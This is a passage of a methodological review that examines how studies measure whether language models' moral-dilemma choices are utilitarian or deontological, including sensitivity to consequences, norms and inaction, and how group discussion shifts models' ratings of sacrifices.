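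The study therefore does not show whether the 85 models' choices are consequentialist or deontological. It supports the narrower claim that, on average, their choices depend on the number of people at stake when somebody must die.

### Accepting harm and caring about everyone

Utilitarianism requires both a willingness to sacrifice people and equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when we lose a great deal ourselves. Trolley problems rarely test the second, but the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, measures the two attitudes separately. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of nine statements. Five are about *impartial beneficence*, which means promoting the greater good even when one loses out personally, and four are about *instrumental harm*, which means harming some people to bring about more good.

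*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2024) adapts the scale for language models. It adjusts the procedure to reduce known biases in their answers and makes the set of statements ten times as large by adding machine-written ones with help from human experts.

Scoring instrumental harm and impartial beneficence separately can resolve part of the ambiguity in how often a model endorses sacrifice. If a model accepts instrumental harm but scores low on impartial beneficence, concern for everyone's welfare is an unlikely explanation for its sacrificial choices. This would resemble the pattern Kahane and colleagues found in people, where endorsing the sacrifice was associated with psychopathic traits. A model with the opposite scores would endorse people giving up a great deal for strangers but reject harming an innocent person for the same purpose. Researchers using only trolley dilemmas would classify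 this model as deontological and overlook its impartial beneficence.

But the instrumental harm score has the same weakness as the sacrificial rate. In every statement, the harm leads to a greater good, so a model may agree because it gives great weight to the good or little weight to the norm. Separating these two explanations would require statements in which the harm outweighs the benefit.

A measure of impartial beneficence can't replace a measure of sensitivity to consequences (C), because the two traits are different. A model's answers could depend strongly on the costs and benefits in a story without supporting the view that people owe strangers large sacrifices, and in human studies the two traits are not reliably related.

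The scale doesn't measure a preference for inaction either, since respondents rate principles rather than choose between acting and not acting. A tendency to agree or disagree with what the prompt proposes could also affect the ratings. A claim about C, N or I that rests on these scores alone is therefore undetermined. The scores are better for checking whether a model is utilitarian in the philosophers' sense, because a low score on impartial beneficence would be strong evidence against that, even if the model often endorsed sacrificing one person to save more.

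## Claims based on changing the consequences alone

Some researchers change the consequences in a story and see whether the model's answer changes. This comes closer to measuring C than counting sacrifices does, but most of these studies add a consequence or make one larger without reversing whether the benefits outweigh the harms. They also lack a matching change in the norm, so they can't separate N from I.

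Votes from an online trolley game illustrate the problem. According to *Pull or Not to Pull?*, 73% of votes favoured pulling the lever when it would save five people and kill one, and 68% did when it would save five and kill four. Each question drew about 15 million votes. Pulling the lever saves more people than it kills in both cases, so someone who always minimised deaths would pull it both times, as would someone who always pulls levers. The drop of 5 percentage points suggests that the size of the benefit matters to some people, but it isn't an estimate of C, which would require a version in which pulling the lever kills more people than it saves.

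### Adding a reason to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 short dilemmas. In each dilemma, one of the two options breaks a rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma and reviewed these by hand.

In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variation adds the hostages' screams and pleas for help, and the relational variation makes the hostages your family.

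Each model answered each version 60 times, with different forms of the question and both orders of the options. The *preference shift* is the share of rule-breaking answers in the variation minus the share in the original dilemma. A shift of 1 means the model always kept the rule in the original and always broke it in the variation.

Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15, and the consequentialist variations had the largest average effect. Good evidence supports the claim that such details make models more likely to break rules.

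Whether the shift reflects C depends on the original dilemma. Killing one gang leader to save several hostages already does more good than harm, so the variation mostly spells out a benefit that the story implies. GPT-4o had instructions to leave the core outcomes unchanged. Both versions therefore describe a prohibited action whose benefits outweigh its harms, and the CNI model predicts no shift, whatever the value of C. In dilemmas where the balance is less clear, the added clause may tip it, and the shift would then partly reflect C.

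No variation makes breaking the rule do more harm than good, so we can't tell whether a model would then go back to keeping the rule. The study also doesn't change the norm while keeping the story the same. Some of its rules, such as "do your duty", can require action, but they come with their own stories, so comparing them with the prohibitions wouldn't isolate the effect of the norm.

### Complete reversals

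Sauter and Schirmer report that larger closed-source models often show "hyper-utilitarian" behaviour, in which consequences override all other considerations. In one dilemma, the choice was whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people became moderately more willing to ban the user. For some models, the share of responses favouring a ban rose from 0 to 1.

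This reversal is compatible with a C of either 0 or 1 in this dilemma. If the ban already did more good than harm in the original version, a model with a C of 1 would have banned the user from the start. A model that never banned the user in that version therefore has a C of 0, and something else about the added text changed its answer. If the ban did more harm than good until the variation added a benefit, the reversal means that C is 1.

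The emotional variation of this dilemma, which mentions "sleepless nights and anxiety", also completely reversed the answers of models from the GPT-4 and Claude series. The models seem to be responding to whatever the prompt emphasises, but sleepless nights are also a harm that the ban would relieve, so a utilitarian would count them. This second reversal therefore doesn't rule out a high C.

The relational variations are a better test because replacing strangers with your family doesn't change how many people suffer, so it shouldn't matter to a utilitarian. GPT-5.1's average shift was 0.053 for the consequentialist variations and 0.047 for the relational ones, so its answers moved almost as much when the total harm stayed the same. For Qwen3-8B, the shifts were 0.175 and 0.061, or 0.116 and 0.051 with reasoning turned on. Outcomes had a larger effect on that model, though emphasis could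 still explain this.

New versions of the ban dilemma could separate the two explanations:

| Added to the dilemma | Answer that follows the balance | Answer that follows the emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| The ban would protect many people from serious harm, described vividly | Ban | Ban |
| The ban would spare people some irritation, described vividly, but leave the user homeless | Don't ban | Ban |
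| The ban would prevent several deaths but disappoint the user's fans, described vividly | Ban | Don't ban |

A control that adds an irrelevant detail would also help, by showing how much the answers shift when nothing morally relevant has changed. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no such control. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses one, adding morally irrelevant text or pictures to dilemmas of high and low ambiguity.

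The comparison with people exaggerates the contrast. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so the human shift is a difference between groups. If 30% of people would completely reverse their answer between versions, the human shift would be 0.3, even though each of those people would reverse as fully as the model did.

Complete reversals aren't typical of closed models either. Their average shift for the consequentialist variations was 0.091, compared with 0.111 for open models and 0.083 for people, though the people answered fewer dilemmas. If "hyper-utilitarian" means a C close to 1, the claim is undetermined. These averages give little reason to think closed models generally respond to consequences much more than people do.

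Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that people respond more to relationships than to consequences, while most models do the reverse. The human shifts were 0.122 for relationships (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.19) and 0.083 for consequences (0.04 to 0.13). These intervals overlap so much that it is unclear which shift is larger in people.

Finally, they describe the models' sensitivity as "pattern-based mimicry" rather than genuine moral discernment. This is also undetermined, because mimicry and discernment could produce the same shifts. Their experiment on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B doesn't settle the question. They computed how the added clauses changed the activations, giving more weight to dilemmas where the clause had led to more rule-breaking. They then added this difference to the activations while the model answered the original dilemmas, which contained no added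 consequences. Rule-breaking still increased, so the difference may represent a general readiness to break rules (a lower N) rather than attention to outcomes.

### Flip rates and C

Another common measure is the *flip rate*, the share of dilemmas in which a model changes its answer when the consequences change. A model can flip often and still have a low C if its flips don't follow the balance of benefits and costs. Imagine two models that each answer 100 dilemmas about prohibited actions, once with greater benefits and once with greater costs:

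| | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in both versions | 30 | 10 |
| Acts in neither version | 30 | 80 |
| Acts only when the benefits are greater | 22 | 10 |
| Acts only when the costs are greater | 18 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Rate of action with greater benefits | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Rate of action with greater costs | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The erratic model flips four times as often, but in 18 of its 40 flips it accepts the action when it does more harm than good and rejects it when it does more good than harm. C counts the flips that follow the balance of good and harm and subtracts those that go against it, so these 18 cancel out most of the other 22. A model that answered by coin toss would flip half the time and have a C of 0.

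The flip rate sets an upper limit on C. If a model flips in 10% of dilemmas, its C is at most 0.10, provided that the two versions of each dilemma reverse the balance of consequences.

Sauter and Schirmer checked whether flips were just noise by counting the dilemmas on which a model was almost evenly split to begin with. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few of these but still flipped often, so randomness probably doesn't explain their flips. The check can't show whether their flips follow the balance of consequences, because every variation gives a reason to break the rule.

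### Larger models that seldom flipped

Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about larger models. They tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas between two values, such as truth and loyalty. They then added a bad consequence to the action a model had chosen and a good one to the alternative, to see whether the model would abandon its choice.

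GPT-4o switched in 5.6% of the dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B switched in 9–10%, Mistral-7B in 21.0% and Qwen2-7B in 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger and more advanced models lean towards deontology, because they keep to their values regardless of the outcome.

GPT-4o's C could be no higher than about 0.06 if the added consequences had reversed the balance every time, but many of them are too weak to do that. In one dilemma, a conservationist discovers illegal logging that endangers several species in a protected area, and the local community depends on logging for jobs. The bad consequence of reporting it is possible economic hardship, and the good consequence of keeping quiet is avoiding that hardship. The story has already mentioned this risk, so someone who thought the loss of habitat was worse would still report the logging. Even a respondent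 with a C of 1 might therefore never change their answer in dilemmas like this.

Keeping to a choice doesn't show respect for a norm either, because both options in each dilemma serve a value, and sometimes that value is itself about consequences. For example, where models had a consistent preference, they chose long-term benefits over short-term ones 84% of the time. A model that consistently chooses long-term benefits isn't ignoring outcomes. The study also doesn't vary the norm, so we can't estimate N.

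The high flip rates of the smaller models may be mostly due to instability. Yuan and colleagues asked about each dilemma in four ways, without adding any consequences, and Qwen2-7B gave the same answer all four times in fewer than half of the dilemmas. Its flip rate of 31.9% is therefore weak evidence that it responds to consequences. Between 17% and 25% of Mistral-7B's answers to the prompts used for the comparison were invalid.

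The question may also have changed with the consequences. The model must choose "Action A" or "Action B" in the original prompt, but in the printed prompts that give one action a good consequence and the other a bad one, it must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it recommends A over B. The paper's text describes the same format throughout, so the difference may be a printing error. If it isn't, a model that tended to say "yes" would stay with A, or switch to it, regardless of the consequences.

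The results show only that mild consequences favoring the other option seldom changed larger models' choices, which doesn't establish whether those models lean deontological. A more informative comparison would take the rate of choosing A when A has the good consequence and B the bad one, and subtract the rate when the consequences are swapped. Yuan and colleagues ran both versions but reported the standard deviation across four versions, which doesn't show the direction of the changes.

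### Similar effects under different labels

The two studies' results are closer than their labels suggest. A model that completely reversed its answer in 5–15% of dilemmas and kept it in the rest would show an average shift of 0.05 to 0.15. That is close to the 5.6–10% flip rates that Yuan and colleagues took as a sign of deontology. The "hyper-utilitarian" label is based on individual dilemmas with very large shifts, while the "deontological" label is based on an average.

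The trends are partly consistent. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to the variations than older ones, and newer releases from most providers followed the rules more often in the original dilemmas.

Three differences in design could explain the rest of the disagreement:

- **The dilemmas.** One study asks whether to break a rule for some benefit, and the other asks which of two legitimate values to favour.
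- **The added consequences.** Sauter and Schirmer give only a reason for breaking the rule, while the additions in *Right vs. Right* often repeat a drawback that the story has already mentioned.
- **The starting point.** A model that always keeps a rule has plenty of room to shift towards breaking it. But if a model's preference is very strong, a mild consequence may not be enough to move it at all.

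The results of Yuan and colleagues fit the last explanation. Models with consistent preferences chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, and added consequences changed their answers to these dilemmas least. They chose mercy over justice only 68% of the time, and added consequences changed those answers most.

Later work also suggests that the verdict depends on the dilemmas. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed most when the prompt strongly cued the harm-minimising answer. It describes the models as not consistently consequentialist or deontological. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* found that advanced models gave more deontological reasons in balanced scenarios and more consequentialist ones in imbalanced scenarios.

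The most recent evidence comes from *CORDA* (August 2026), a benchmark. Each of the ten models tested pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs of the switch dilemma. Across the benchmark, however, their default answers best fitted a ranking that puts avoiding direct personal harm above minimising total harm. This tendency was strongest in medical scenarios and scenarios with mixed entities, where models often did not follow instructions to minimise total harm if that meant actively causing harm.

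The same ten models could look utilitarian or deontological, depending on which dilemmas a researcher chose. *CORDA* calls its ranking deontological but treats it as a description of behaviour, not as direct evidence of a moral hierarchy inside the models. Even as a description, the label is uncertain, because refusing to cause direct harm could come from high sensitivity to norms (N) or a strong preference for inaction (I).

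### The same dilemmas with and without stated consequences

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) mainly studied whether demographic information changes models' decisions. They also gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas with and without a statement of each option's negative consequences. Most models made the same decision both times in 73% to 97% of the dilemmas. One model did so in 100%, but that figure covers only nine dilemmas, and the 97% figure covers 58.

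The evidence supports Shafiei and colleagues' conclusion that the text of the dilemma carries most of the information behind the decision. This does not imply that the models have a low C, because people and models can often work out the main consequences for themselves.

In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague and close friend bullying students and can either stay silent or report it. In the added text, staying silent leads to worse bullying and eventually to the teacher losing the job, while reporting it ends the friendship. Someone who cared only about consequences would probably choose to report the bullying even without the added text. The added text also gives both options bad consequences, so it needn't favour either one.

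To measure C, researchers would have to reverse the consequences, not leave them out. Suppose the colleague is retiring tomorrow, and reporting the bullying would lead the school to punish the students who complained. If the model still recommends reporting it, and also keeps its recommendation in many other reversed stories, that would be evidence of a low C. The low estimates of C for three open models did come from reversed stories, but only 12 of them.

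The published figures also give a rough idea of where the changed decisions went. Three people voted on each dilemma after reading the consequences, and Shafiei and colleagues report how often each model agreed with the majority. Four models gave usable answers to all 100 dilemmas both times, so we can work out how many of their changes brought them into line with the human vote:

| Model | Decisions changed | Towards the human vote | Away from it |
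|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| Ministral-8B | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B changed the most decisions, and most of its changes moved it away from the human vote. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The other three models moved towards the vote about as often as away from it. If the consequences had a clear direction and the models followed it, we would expect most changes to move towards the vote.

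This is only weak evidence that the changes were unrelated to the balance of good and bad consequences. The people voted on which option to follow, not on which had better consequences, and they often disagreed. Their agreement after reading the consequences was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, barely higher than the 0.32 before they read them.

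## Whether groups of models become more utilitarian

Groups of people tend to accept sacrifices more readily than individuals do. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Anita Keshmirian, Razan Baltaji and colleagues report a similar shift in language models that discuss a dilemma with each other. There is good evidence that discussion leads the models to rate some sacrifices more favorably. The researchers used CNI dilemmas to investigate why, but the reason is much less clear.

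### What discussion changed

Keshmirian and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma3, Llama3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen. Working alone, a model read about someone's decision, wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In groups, two or three copies of the model discussed the decision for six rounds, with instructions to aim for consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

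The main test used sacrificial dilemmas from Greene's research. In "personal" dilemmas, someone harms a person directly, while in "impersonal" ones the harm is less direct. For example, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect other people with a deadly disease, and there is no legal way to stop him. Poisoning the patient is personal, while pressing a hospital override that automatically ends his life is impersonal.

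Discussion raised the ratings of personal sacrifices by 0.594 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a model working alone rated a personal sacrifice above 4 in 30% of its answers, it would do so in about 44% after discussion. Ratings of impersonal sacrifices did not change significantly. The conference poster gives slightly different estimates, 0.635 for personal dilemmas and −0.023 for impersonal ones.

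These are the estimates for each model in personal dilemmas. The last column converts them using the same imaginary starting point of 30%:

| Model | Rise in log-odds | Ratings above 4 after discussion, if 30% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama3.3 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's rise appeared only in groups larger than two. For the six models together, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

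The published p-values are probably too small. The regression allowed average ratings to differ between dilemmas, but it assumed that discussion shifts them all equally. Ratings from copies in the same discussion are also not independent. Still, the pooled estimate is 11.7 times its standard error. Even if ten repeats of a dilemma gave only as much information as one, it would be 3.7 times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a rise in ratings.

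### How far the rise extends

A model can raise its rating without changing its verdict. In personal dilemmas, the models' average solo ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the neutral point of 4. A model that moves from 2 to 3 rates the sacrifice as less unacceptable, but still unacceptable. The estimates don't show how often discussion turned a rejection into an acceptance.

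One printed discussion concerns a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will perform a fatal experiment on one of your two children, or on both if you refuse to choose. Two copies of a model first rated choosing a child at 2 and 3. Both ratings had risen to 6 by the end, and the copies' private ratings were 7 and 6. Their messages mentioned minimising harm but also repeatedly praised each other's higher ratings, so part of the rise may come from a tendency to agree.

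Ratings of impersonal dilemmas stayed about the same, however, so a general drift towards higher ratings would not explain all the results. Keshmirian and colleagues also told some copies to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. Ratings fell by 0.323 during discussions between a deontologist and a utilitarian, but rose by 0.377 between two deontologists. Compared with solo ratings, ratings rose by 0.29 in pairs of the same model and fell by 0.30 in pairs of different models.

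The prompt for the private ratings included the whole discussion, so those ratings are less independent than "private" suggests. People who judge dilemmas alone, then together, then alone again have given more utilitarian judgments in the group than either time alone. The models' higher private ratings don't show that discussion affected them more lastingly than it affects people, because a model without the transcript would be back in the solo setting.

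The evidence supports the claim that discussion raises acceptance of sacrifices in personal dilemmas, for pairs or groups of three made up of the same model. The claim that groups of language models are more utilitarian is too general. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites the finding as showing that groups of three models make more utilitarian judgments than individual models, but omits the limit to personal dilemmas. If "more utilitarian" means more sensitive to consequences (a higher C), the main test can't establish it, because all its dilemmas are sacrificial.

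A higher C could have a much larger effect on personal dilemmas than on impersonal ones, even though the doctor's two options have the same consequences. C can raise the sacrificial rate only by replacing refusals, and a model that already accepts most impersonal sacrifices has few refusals left to replace. The limit to personal dilemmas is therefore consistent with a higher C, and also with weaker resistance to direct harm.

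### Would a higher C produce this pattern?

The CNI dilemmas could have separated these explanations. Keshmirian and colleagues compared group ratings with solo ratings in each of the four conditions but report no fitted values of C, N or I. Wu and Deng fitted these parameters to pairs of models, but the changes they found are weak when each dilemma is counted only once.

With the six models pooled, ratings rose significantly only for required actions with greater benefits, by 0.328 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.0449). Keshmirian and colleagues took this to mean that discussion raises C when the action is morally permissible, without changing N or I. But consequences and the norm both favour acting in that condition. A higher C, a higher N or a lower I would each raise its ratings.

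A higher C should also show up elsewhere. Treat a rating above some fixed point as accepting the action, so that the CNI equations apply. Increasing C by a small amount, d, changes the rates of acceptance as follows:

- Prohibited action with greater benefits rises by (N + I − NI)d.
- Prohibited action with greater costs falls by (1−N)(1−I)d.
- Required action with greater benefits rises by (1−N)I × d.
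- Required action with greater costs falls by [N + (1−N)(1−I)]d.

The first rise is larger than the third by N × d. So if models are at all sensitive to norms, a higher C raises acceptance of the sacrifice more than acceptance of the required action with greater benefits. Acceptance of the required action has less room to rise, because most respondents already accept an action that both consequences and norms favour.

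Suppose a model starts with a C of 0.2, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.5. To produce the reported rise of 0.33 in log-odds for required actions with greater benefits, C would have to increase to 0.39. The other conditions would then change too:

| Condition | Alone | In a group | Change in log-odds | Significant change in the pooled results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, greater benefits | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.58 | No |
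| Prohibited, greater costs | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.33 | No |
| Required, greater benefits | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.33 | Yes |
| Required, greater costs | 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.58 | No |

The study found no change in the two conditions where a higher C should have the most effect, but it did find a change in one of the conditions where a higher C should have the least. The exact figures depend on the starting values, but a higher C raises the log-odds for the sacrifice at least as much as for the required action with greater benefits, whatever N and I are.

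The lack of significant changes in the other conditions is still only weak evidence against a higher C. An estimate of 0.328 with a z of 3.067 would normally have a p-value of about 0.002, so the reported 0.0449 must include a correction for making many comparisons. That value matches a correction for comparing eight averages, one for each condition in each setting. With that correction, and if the other standard errors are similar, a change of up to about 0.32 in any other condition would not count as significant. So the other conditions may have changed almost as much as the one with the significant change.

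The significant CNI result is also less secure than the rise in personal dilemmas. If each CNI dilemma were repeated ten times and the ten repeats gave only as much information as one, z would fall from 3.067 to about 1, and there would be no clear change to explain.

Even taken literally, the pattern doesn't fit the conclusion. A rise in one condition alone makes the two benefits-minus-costs differences unequal, which no change in C, N and I can do. If the scores are calculated as plain differences, such a rise increases the scores for consequences and norms by the same amount, so it would be just as reasonable to conclude that the groups had become more sensitive to norms.

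### QwQ, GPT-4.1 and Llama3.3

The results for separate models are harder to interpret, partly because the labels and signs are inconsistent. Keshmirian and colleagues call a condition "action" or "omission" according to which option has the better outcome, and "congruent" if the norm favours that option too. This table matches their labels to the four conditions and lists the changes they describe:

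| Condition | Their label | QwQ | GPT-4.1 | Llama3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, greater benefits | Action-incongruent | | Rise (0.427) | Rise (−0.868) |
| Prohibited, greater costs | Omission-congruent | | | Rise (−0.868) |
| Required, greater benefits | Action-congruent | Rise (−0.363) | | Rise, for "worst" outcomes |
| Required, greater costs | Omission-incongruent | | | |

The text reports rises for GPT-4.1 and the pooled models, where the estimates are positive, but also for QwQ and Llama3.3, where they are negative. Perhaps some estimates are solo ratings minus group ratings and others are group minus solo. If not, two of the descriptions are backwards.

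The study describes QwQ as favouring the best outcome whether or not this breaks a norm, and concludes that discussion strengthens its cost-benefit reasoning. But a steady preference for the best outcome would be evidence that C is high in both settings, not that it increased. If C had increased, QwQ should also have become more accepting of sacrifices and less accepting of actions whose costs outweigh their benefits. The study reports a change only for required actions whose benefits outweigh their costs, with a p-value of 0.0395.

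Discussion raised GPT-4.1's ratings only for prohibited actions whose benefits exceeded their costs (p = 0.0492). Keshmirian and colleagues infer that the model is generally deontological but will break a rule if the gain is large enough. Greater sensitivity to consequences (C), less sensitivity to norms (N) or a weaker preference for inaction (I) could each explain the rise. Testing whether GPT-4.1 makes exceptions for large gains would require stories with benefits of several sizes, including some that only just exceed the costs.

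**Llama3.3.** The study describes Llama3.3's groups as maximising good outcomes, but also as more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes. A higher C would lower ratings for actions with worse outcomes, so higher ratings for them would count against it. If ratings rose in all three conditions named in the text, a lower I would be the simplest explanation, because a lower N would reduce acceptance of actions that a norm requires.

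However, the text reports the worst outcomes in the "action-congruent" condition, where acting has the better outcome and respects the norm. It also describes Llama3.3 as endorsing interventions that maximise welfare in the "omission-congruent" condition, where doing nothing maximises welfare. Both descriptions would make sense if the two labels were swapped, but only the ratings could confirm that this was the mistake.

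A separate questionnaire compares harmful actions, such as flipping a switch, with harmful omissions, such as failing to divert a train. Discussion raised QwQ's ratings by 1.59 for actions and 0.33 for omissions, and Qwen3's by 1.59 and 0.47. This is some evidence of a weaker preference for inaction (I) in those two models. But their results for actions have the same estimate, standard error and z, so one row may be a copying error. In contrast, Qwen2.5's ratings fell by 1.23 for actions and rose by 0.85 for omissions.

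The descriptions of the models also changed between versions of the study. The poster calls QwQ "action focused" and GPT-4.1 an "impartial utilitarian" that becomes more concerned with everyone's welfare in groups. It describes Gemma3 as utilitarian only when its actions stay within moral norms, but Gemma3 had the largest rise on personal dilemmas, where accepting the sacrifice breaks a norm.

### Weaker norms or greater impartiality

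The abstract's explanation differs from that of the pooled CNI analysis. The abstract attributes the shift in human groups to greater sensitivity to consequences (a higher C), whereas it describes changes in the models such as weaker sensitivity to norms and greater impartiality. The pooled CNI result doesn't support weaker sensitivity to norms (a lower N), because that would reduce acceptance of actions that norms require, and the only significant change was a rise in acceptance of those actions.

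The evidence for both explanations comes mainly from the two scores of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. According to the text, discussion significantly increased impartial beneficence across the models. But the estimates in the table are negative for five of the six:

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | −0.27 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
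| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

If positive numbers mean higher scores in groups, five models became more willing to accept instrumental harm but no more impartial, and three of them became significantly less impartial. If positive numbers mean higher scores alone, the same three became more impartial, but five models became less willing to accept harm. Neither reading makes both scores rise in most of the models. The first reading fits the rise in personal dilemmas better, and would count against impartiality as the cause of that rise. The second fits the paper's text but would be hard to reconcile with the rise.

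Even a clear increase in acceptance of instrumental harm could come from a higher C instead of a lower N.

The models' written arguments don't settle the question either. An automated classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments as expressing disgust, compared with 19% of group arguments. This may suggest weaker aversion to harm, but models can express less disgust without becoming less sensitive to norms. People who read a sample of the arguments tended to find them more utilitarian when the model's rating was higher (a correlation of 0.58). That is a useful check on the ratings, but a model can give a utilitarian argument for a choice it would have made even if the consequences were worse.

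### The comparison with people

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025), by Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, fitted the model to human judgments and tested all three explanations for groups' greater acceptance of sacrifices. Groups had a higher C than individuals. The study found no difference in N or I, though small differences remain possible. The result supports the view that people pay more attention to consequences when they decide together.

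Keshmirian and colleagues say that this human shift occurs when norms are not at stake, and that their pooled result mirrors it. But a higher C in human groups means that consequences have more influence on judgments of both prohibited and required actions, and the pooled ratings from language models do not show that pattern.

We don't yet know whether language models become more utilitarian in groups for different reasons than people do, or whether the models' shift comes from higher sensitivity to consequences, lower sensitivity to norms or greater impartiality. The explanation may well differ between models, as Keshmirian and colleagues suggest, but the ratings for separate conditions don't yet show which explanation applies to which model.

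### A reanalysis of the existing ratings

Keshmirian and colleagues could test the three CNI explanations without running any more discussions, because they already have ratings in all four conditions:

1. **Check what each rating refers to.** A rating should measure acceptance of the action in every condition. If a story describes someone who decided not to act, a high rating means acceptance of inaction. Subtracting the rating from 8 would put it on the same scale, but a model can find both acting and not acting acceptable, so the results should be reported with and without these stories.

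2. **Turn the ratings into choices.** Ratings above 4 count as accepting the action and ratings below 4 as rejecting it. A rating of exactly 4 is neither, so the main analysis should leave it out and a second one should count it as half an acceptance. The original analysis rounded fractional ratings, which made up 2.5% of the total. The usual rounding function turns both 3.5 and 4.5 into 4, so the reanalysis should use the ratings as the models gave them.

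3. **Fit C, N and I for each model.** There should be separate estimates for the solo setting, pairs and groups of three, with a test of whether each parameter changed. Pooling the models first could hide opposite changes.

4. **Estimate the uncertainty from whole stories.** Resampling should keep all four versions of a story together, along with their repeats, and keep the ratings from each discussion together.

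The choice of 4 as the dividing line also needs checking. The models' solo ratings of personal sacrifices were mostly low, and if the same is true of the CNI dilemmas, few ratings of prohibited actions may exceed 4. Repeating the analysis with the line at 3 and at 5, or calculating differences from the average ratings without turning the ratings into choices, would show whether the conclusions depend on where the line is drawn.

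If C rises and the other parameters stay about the same, that model's shift resembles the one in people. A fall in N would support the abstract's explanation. A fall in I would be harder to interpret, because a group that only became more generous with its ratings would raise them in all four conditions and seem readier to act. To distinguish generosity from readiness to act, researchers would need new ratings of how acceptable it is not to act in the same stories, which would rise only if the group had become more generous.
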